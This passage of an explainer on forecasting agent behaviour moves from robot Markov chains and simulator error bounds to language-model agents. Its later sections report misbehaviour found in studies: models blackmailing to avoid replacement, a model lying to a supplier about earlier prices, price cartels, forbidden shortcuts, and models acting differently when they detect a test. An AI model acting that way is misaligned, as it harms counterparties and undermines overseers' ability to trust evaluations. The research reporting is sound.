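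The question about reaching the goal concerns a distant outcome, but participants had already watched videos in which the agent failed under interference and succeeded with protection. They could have remembered the outcome instead of working it out from the explanation. Participants also chose which of two agents was safer. They were correct 84% of the time on average with the plain graph and 81% with the combined one, but Shefin and colleagues point out that people could see the final outcomes in the graphs.

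A direct test would show people an unfamiliar starting state and an explanation, ask for the probability of an event within a given number of steps, and compare their answers with the results of many rollouts. A yes-or-no question would be too crude, because someone who correctly believes that the delivery robot has a 61% chance of being stranded by step fifty would give the same answer as someone who believes it has a 95% chance.

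Comparing a stated probability with a single run is not much better. The usual score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 61%, a person who gives exactly that answer has an average error of 0.238, while a person who knows nothing and answers 50% has 0.250. It would take a great many runs to show that the first person knew more. Comparing both answers with the frequency in a large set of rollouts shows that 61% is correct and 50% is 11 percentage points too low. The test should also include starting states with very different risks, so that people can't do well just by learning the robot's average risk.

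### Which form suits whom

The evidence favours searchable recordings for developers looking for a fault. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with an automatic selection such as HIGHLIGHTS for an overview, then using queries to test ideas. They concede that queries may be unnecessary work for someone who wants only a general impression. The participants who looked for faults had all taken a course in AI or machine learning, so they can reasonably stand in for developers but not for operators.

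Operators would probably learn most about a robot's purpose from clips of similar moments. As with rollouts, the clips need to be shown with how often the event occurs in a larger set of similar recordings. But 53% accuracy with four clearly defined goals is too low to base an intervention on, and the Ms Pac-Man study did not ask anyone to decide whether to intervene. Towers cites a 2025 paper by Gyevnár and Towers that distinguishes two main uses of explanations, finding faults and working alongside an agent, and most of these experiments are closer to the first. Practice questions with answers might also help, since several lay users of the query system said its menus became clearer once they had to answer questions about them.

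Domain experts are best placed to write the descriptions that students liked in the plan clips. Milestones may also suit domain experts, because the SSX participants had technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily AI experts. Chess players are the closest to domain experts in these studies. One highlighting method helped them and another did serious harm, which is a reason to test any highlighting before using it.

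None of these forms gives an auditor the probability that a permit requires, but recordings can help in deciding which events to measure.

These studies did not ask people such as the wheelchair user on the pavement what they could learn from an explanation. A short video of the robot meeting a wheelchair would probably help them more than a chart of predicted rewards, but that is a guess based largely on how people responded to computer games.

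## Why explanations weaken as the horizon grows

An operator can read a fifty-step forecast correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion, because the forecast may be wrong. Part of the difficulty is chance, which no explanation removes. Even someone who knows the delivery robot's transition table exactly can't always predict which state a robot that is working now will be in later. Their best guess is right 90% of the time one step ahead, 64% at step twenty and 48% at step thirty-five. A longer horizon doesn't always make prediction harder, though. By step one hundred the best guess is right 85% of the time, because most robots are stranded by then.

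An explanation can account for chance by giving a probability instead of a guess. The other errors affect the probability itself, and more rollouts don't reduce them.

### A simulator that is slightly wrong

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event, which equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. Suppose the simulator uses the robot's earlier table, but a real robot that is working stays working with probability 0.89, charges with probability 0.08 and is stranded with probability 0.03. The distance between the simulated and real rows for the working state is half of 0.01 + 0 + 0.01, or 0.01. Let ε be the largest such distance for any state.

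To see what ε does over h steps, start a simulated robot and a real one in the same state and draw one random number between 0 and 1 for both. Below 0.89 both keep working, in the next 0.08 both charge, and in the next 0.02 both are stranded. Only in the last 0.01 do they part, when the simulated robot works and the real one is stranded. In general, two robots in the same state can make the same move with probability at least 1 − ε, so the chance that they have parted by step h is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ʰ. Until they part, every event has happened to both or to neither. Therefore

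|P_simulated(event) − P_real(event)| ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ʰ ≤ hε

| Steps ahead | Stranded, simulated | Stranded, real | Difference | Bound hε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 25% | 8 points | 10 points |
| 20 | 31% | 43% | 12 points | 20 points |
| 50 | 61% | 76% | 15 points | 50 points |
| 100 | 85% | 94% | 9 points | 100 points |

The actual difference peaks at about 15 points near step 43 and then shrinks, because almost every robot is eventually stranded at either rate. The bound keeps growing because it has to cover the worst case. If the simulated robots never broke down and the real ones broke down on 1% of steps, the forecast for step 50 would be 0%, while the true figure would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

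Few operators could rule out an error of this size. Suppose the 2% rate comes from twenty strandings in 1,000 recorded working steps. Two standard errors either side give a range from 1.1% to 2.9%. With the charging rate unchanged, the chance of being stranded by step fifty is 40% at the low end and 74% at the high end. Ten thousand rollouts at the 2% rate would give 61%, plus or minus one point, but that margin leaves out the uncertainty in the rate itself, so the operator should be shown the range from 40% to 74%.

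### Errors that multiply

Developers often replace a hand-written simulator with a learned dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. To predict further ahead, the network uses each predicted state as the input for its next prediction. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* gives this reuse of predictions as one reason not to explain an agent with rollouts of a learned model.

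*Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) derived a bound on the resulting error. Let ε now be a distance, the largest error of a single prediction, and let L be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two nearby states. Each step stretches the old error by at most L and adds at most ε, so after h steps the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹)

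Suppose each step adds an error of up to 1 cm and multiplies earlier errors by at most L. After fifty steps, the total error can reach 50 cm if L = 1, and 11.6 metres if L = 1.1, which is enough to put the robot in the wrong street. If L = 0.9, the error never exceeds 10 cm, because each step shrinks earlier errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, makes the same point about accumulating errors and adds that an agent that plans inside a flawed model may exploit the model's errors. A forecast from that model would then be too optimistic, because behaviour that works in the model may not work on the street.

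A developer can measure how fast the error grows. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) runs a model forward and compares its predictions with the true trajectory at every step, after scaling each part of the state to the same range. It is sensible to end the explanation at the horizon where the error becomes too large for the operator's question.

Another remedy is to predict several steps ahead directly. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (2019) makes a separate prediction for each number of steps, so no prediction is used as input to another. Its bound on the error in total reward is a constant times the sum of the errors of these predictions. Temporal Policy Decomposition also avoids a dynamics model, although its prediction for each horizon is still learned from the prediction for the one before. The errors from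 each horizon add up rather than multiply. If every horizon adds an error of at most δ and there is no discount, the total after h steps is at most hδ.

Developers can also train several models and compare their forecasts. According to the textbook, disagreement suggests that the models may be extrapolating beyond their data. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems when all the models were trained on the same records. For example, ten models trained only on data from summer streets may all make the same wrong forecast for January.

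### A starting state with something missing

In the robot chain, the operator knows everything relevant about the present. Suppose instead that half of the robots have a worn motor, which the control room can't see. A worn robot is stranded on 3% of working steps and a sound one on 1%. The average is 2%, so the original table passes a test of one-step predictions at the start of a shift. By step fifty, 76% of the worn robots and 37% of the sound ones are stranded, or 56% overall. The table gives 61% because it keeps the 2% rate, even though the worn robots tend to fail early and leave mostly sound ones at work.

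When the starting state is only partly known, the correct forecast is an average of the forecasts for each possible state, weighted by how likely that state is. A forecast of "56%" can therefore be right for the fleet as a whole but wrong for every robot in it. Showing the operator both cases is better when they would lead to different decisions, and it also makes clear that inspecting the motor would be worthwhile.

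The robot's history is evidence about its hidden condition. A robot that is still working after fifty steps has a 72% chance of being sound, so the forecast made then should be more favourable than the first. A method that uses only the current state, "working", would give the same forecast both times.

### Other actors, new conditions and surprises

Suppose the operator tries new software on one robot, which always finds the market charger free. When all twenty robots receive the software, they arrive together and queue. A longer trial with one robot would not have revealed this queue. The simulation therefore has to include the other robots with the policies they will actually use. It also has to be run with more than one version of any people whose behaviour is uncertain, such as pedestrians who may or may not step aside.

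People also respond to forecasts. If the operator sends a van to every robot with a high stated risk, fewer of those robots will be stranded, and the forecast will seem too pessimistic. Whoever issues the forecast should state whether the risks are calculated as if nobody will step in.

The simulator's error is harder to quantify in conditions unlike those in the data, because ε is unknown where there are no records. But an error in a state matters only if the agent gets there. The argument with two robots therefore bounds the difference more tightly, by the sum of the errors at the states the agent passes through, averaged over its simulated futures. Suppose the simulator is accurate except on ice, where it is completely wrong. If the robot has a 5% chance of reaching ice within fifty steps, its forecast can be wrong by at most five percentage points. In a cold week that chance might be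 60%, and the same simulator would be almost useless. A developer can therefore report what share of the rollouts entered conditions without records.

Any list of possible future events will leave some out. Baier and colleagues mention side effects of the agent's own actions and changes in its surroundings as two sources of such events. Past records only loosely limit how often they might occur. By the rule of three, if a thousand recorded steps contain none, a rate of 0.3% per step is still plausible, which would mean a 14% chance of at least one in the next fifty steps. A forecast can include "something else" as an outcome, and anyone who keeps the full recordings can go back and count an event after someone has thought of it.

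### What can still be said about the far future

Predictions about long-run behavior can hold even when exact paths can't be predicted. Suppose a van collects stranded robots, and each stranded robot returns to work with probability 0.1 per step. Let w, c and s be the long-run shares of robots working, charging and stranded. As many robots must leave each state as enter it, so c = 0.08w and 0.1s = 0.02w. Since the shares add up to 1, about 78% of the robots are working, 6% are charging and 16% are stranded.

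This holds for any starting state. At step fifty, the chance of being stranded differs by at most 0.2 percentage points between a robot that is stranded now and one that is working now. The system is stable in that the effects of the starting state fade, as they do in continuous problems with L below 1. Model error also stops growing. With a stranding rate of 0.03 instead of 0.02, the long-run share is 22% instead of 16%, and the difference stays near six points at every long horizon.

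But the operator asked what the robot would do from its present state. Once that state no longer affects the forecast, the forecast only describes how the policy behaves in general and gives the operator no reason to treat this robot differently from the others.

Averages over time are also easier to predict than single moments. Nobody can predict whether a robot will be stranded at step 5,000, but over 10,000 steps the share of time it spends stranded will typically be within 1.4 percentage points of the long-run figure. Over 1,000 steps the typical gap is 4.6 points, because one bad spell affects many neighbouring steps.

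Changing the rate doesn't affect an eventual outcome unless that outcome depends on which of two events comes first. Without the van, every robot is eventually stranded whether the rate is 0.02 or 0.03. But the chance that a working robot ever charges falls from 80% to 73% at the higher rate, because the robot has to charge before it is stranded.

Comparisons between policies may also remain reliable. The careful policy, which halves the risk on every working step, lowers the chance of being stranded by step fifty from 61% to 37% if the original rate is 0.02, and from 76% to 50% if it is 0.03. The improvement is about 25 points in both cases, although the higher rate raises the forecast for each policy by 13 to 15 points. An operator therefore needs to know much less about the true rate to choose between the policies than to forecast the outcome of either one, provided the error affects both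 policies in the same way.

When someone needs a forecast from the present state, it helps to forecast fewer steps ahead and repeat the forecast often. At ten steps, the wrong stranding rate causes an error of eight points, about half the error at fifty steps. Each new forecast also starts from the robot's real position, which removes accumulated position error. Repeating the forecast doesn't correct the stranding rate, though, and it doesn't help a city that must decide today on a permit for the whole year.

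### What stays fixed in a language-model agent

A language-model agent is a program that gives a text-generating model a goal and lets it repeatedly use tools, such as email or a search engine. The agent's behaviour depends on the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and on its context, which is the text the model receives before each action. The context includes the agent's instructions, the recent transcript and any notes it has read back from memory. A different search tool or one new sentence of instructions can therefore change the policy even though the weights stay fixed.

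*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested such agents on a simulated vending-machine business. An agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Before each action, the model receives the latest 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of its history. It can keep older information in a scratchpad and two other memory stores.

To restart this agent from day 60, a developer needs the transcript, the stored notes, the instructions, the tools and the settings that control how the model randomly chooses words. The developer also needs a copy of the environment, including the stock, bank balance, unread mail and pending deliveries. If a delivery is missing from the copy, the restarted agent faces a different future. When the state includes all of this, the agent and its environment form a Markov chain, as the robot does, but the chain is far too large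 to write down.

Even a deleted instruction can keep influencing the agent through the transcript. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Thought Branches* with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. For 40 questions on which the hint worked, they took a chain of thought that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, kept the first few sentences of the reasoning and let the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. So if an operator withdraws a bad instruction halfway through a task, the agent may not behave as though it had never received it.

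### Continuing from a saved point

Running an agent repeatedly from a saved point gives a forecast of what it will do from there. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this method to find which sentences in a chain of thought affect the final answer. They chose ten hard mathematics questions that a model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and recorded one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

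Researchers measured the importance of each sentence in a model's reasoning by letting the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it. They excluded continuations in the second set that began with a sentence meaning the same as the original. A sentence's importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers. Sentences that made a plan or went back on an earlier step mattered more than calculations. Many calculations follow from the plan, so the model would probably carry them out anyway.

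The method has the same weakness as forcing a robot to take one different action. A model can return to a removed idea, just as a robot can return to its usual route. Macar and colleagues therefore kept removing the idea until it stopped reappearing. They studied a fictional scenario in which some models resort to blackmail to avoid replacement, and took twenty chains of thought from each of four models, all ending in blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation stopped reappearing after one to four removals, and removing them had almost no effect on whether the model chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect. An operator who read only the transcript might have mistaken the statements about self-preservation for the cause.

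They also tested the effect of inserting a sentence, such as one expressing doubt. Handwritten sentences had almost no effect on the final outcome. Sentences that the model itself had produced at that point, and that had the intended meaning, had much larger effects, and some kinds stopped the blackmail altogether. Yet the handwritten sentences changed the plan in the next few lines about 65% of the time, almost as often as the model's own, at 67%. The model often changed its plan at first and then went back to it, so a forecast that covered only those lines would have been wrong about the outcome. The comparison isn't perfect, because the model's own sentences may fit the situation in ways beyond the meaning the researchers were looking for.

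The models in these experiments used no tools, so copying the text copied the whole state. An agent that has sent an email can't take it back, and a human supplier can't answer the same email a hundred times without knowing about the earlier answers. Continuing such an agent many times from the same state requires simulating the supplier, which brings back the errors of an imperfect simulator.

### How much long runs vary

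Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of them, finished with an average net worth of $2,218, but only $476 in its worst run, in which it sold nothing. In its shortest run, the agent believed its stock had arrived before it actually had. It failed to fill the machine, declared the business closed and then tried to contact the FBI about the daily fee it was still paying. All the models had runs that went wrong. These failures had no clear connection with when the context filled up, so running out of room for the transcript doesn't explain them.

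The best models of 2026 are much more consistent. *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs' harder version of *Vending-Bench*, includes dishonest suppliers and demands for refunds. It simulates a full year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. GPT-6 Astra leads with an average final balance of $15,515 ± $1,074 over five runs, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 ± $2,094. Andon Labs reports that the leading models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year. The leaderboard doesn't define the ±. Single runs of Opus 5 typically differ from the average by 19% if it is the standard deviation, or by about 42% if it is the standard error of the average.

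Five runs also provide little evidence about the risk of disaster. If an agent never goes bankrupt in five runs, its true risk of bankruptcy could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Cost is one reason for so few runs. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a simulated year costs $104 with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with Astra, so a hundred runs would cost about $10,000 and $81,000 respectively.

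The same tests show how much other actors matter. Andon Labs ran three models alone and then had them compete at the same location, in four games:

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 earned about a quarter less in competition than in solo runs, while Opus 5.5 earned only 12% less. A forecast from the solo runs would have been too high for all three and would have ranked Grok above Opus. Their order in competition may be due to chance, since they finished within $200 of each other after only four games.

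Competition also made new kinds of behaviour possible, such as price cartels, which the older Opus 5 proposed or joined in all six of its competitive games. The balances also omit conduct that a business owner would want to know about. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower prices. A list of events that covered only sales, stock and bankruptcy would have missed this.

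### Whether a test shows ordinary behaviour

A robot has no reason to drive differently in a simulator unless the simulator gives it different inputs. A language model, however, may recognise a test from the wording of a task and behave differently as a result. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that this can bias test results in either direction. A model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

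Models do process the two situations differently. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), linear probes like those used on the Sokoban agent distinguished test prompts from prompts typical of ordinary use in all six models tested. Given one prompt of each kind, each model's best probe would correctly identify the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The information is therefore present, but a model might never act on it.

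Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they believe they are being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Sheshadri and colleagues, who examined 25 models for a compliance gap, a difference in how readily a model complies with requests when it believes it is being observed and when it does not. Only five had a gap above 1%. The paper also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that models' explicit remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. OpenAI, however, states that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of behavioural tests.

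Newer models may react more strongly to signs that they are being tested. In a tentative experiment from November 2026, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line was added saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment used a single artificial task and the line that seemed most likely to have an effect. Even without the line, the task was a test, so the 34% isn't an estimate of how often Fable takes shortcuts in ordinary work.

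Recognising a test can also make an agent perform worse. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news article on a post by Andon Labs, reports that Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench 2 and recalled details from the original paper. The model suspected that bankrupt suppliers were traps and that complaints were part of the test. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and ranked twelfth. Its suspicion may have caused the poor result, but the article doesn't compare these runs with runs without that suspicion.

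According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and letting this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct a forecast based on the audit. For example, if a certain misbehaviour never occurred in those 43% of transcripts, and the other 57% are typical of ordinary use, its rate in ordinary use could be about 1.75 times its rate in the audit.

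The available remedy is to run the same task with and without signs of a test. If the results are 7% and 34%, the explanation should include both and warn that results in ordinary use could fall outside that range.

### Comparing forecasts with what happened

Starting from real situations removes many of the signs that a model is being tested. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers took recorded conversations and had a new model write the next reply. They counted how often each kind of misbehaviour occurred and, after the model's release, compared these rates with those in real use. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that they used about 1.3 million conversations and four models. For one of these, GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at any usage data.

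A post about the study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating*, reports that for GPT-5.4 the method correctly predicted whether rates of misbehaviour would rise or fall 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts. These figures cover only the kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the simulations, the model showed signs of recognising a test about as often as in real use, and less often than in traditional evaluations.

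This is good evidence for short forecasts from realistic starting states. It is weaker evidence for long tasks, because a rate per reply doesn't determine the chance over many replies. If a model misbehaves in one reply in a thousand, independently each time, the chance that it does so at least once in 500 replies is 39%. If the misbehaviour comes in clusters, the same rate can mean that most tasks have none and a few have a lot. The recorded conversations also show how people responded to an older model, and people may respond differently to the new one.

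An operator can check the robot's forecasts in the same way, by recording each one with its date and horizon before the outcome is known. If the forecast chance of stranding by step fifty is 61% and the true chance is 76%, it takes about 44 robots for the expected difference to equal two standard errors. The operator can find the mistake sooner by counting strandings per working step. About 780 working steps are enough to tell a rate of 3% from one of 2% with the same confidence, and 44 robots would complete them by about step 27. The operator could then correct the rate and issue a new forecast before step fifty.
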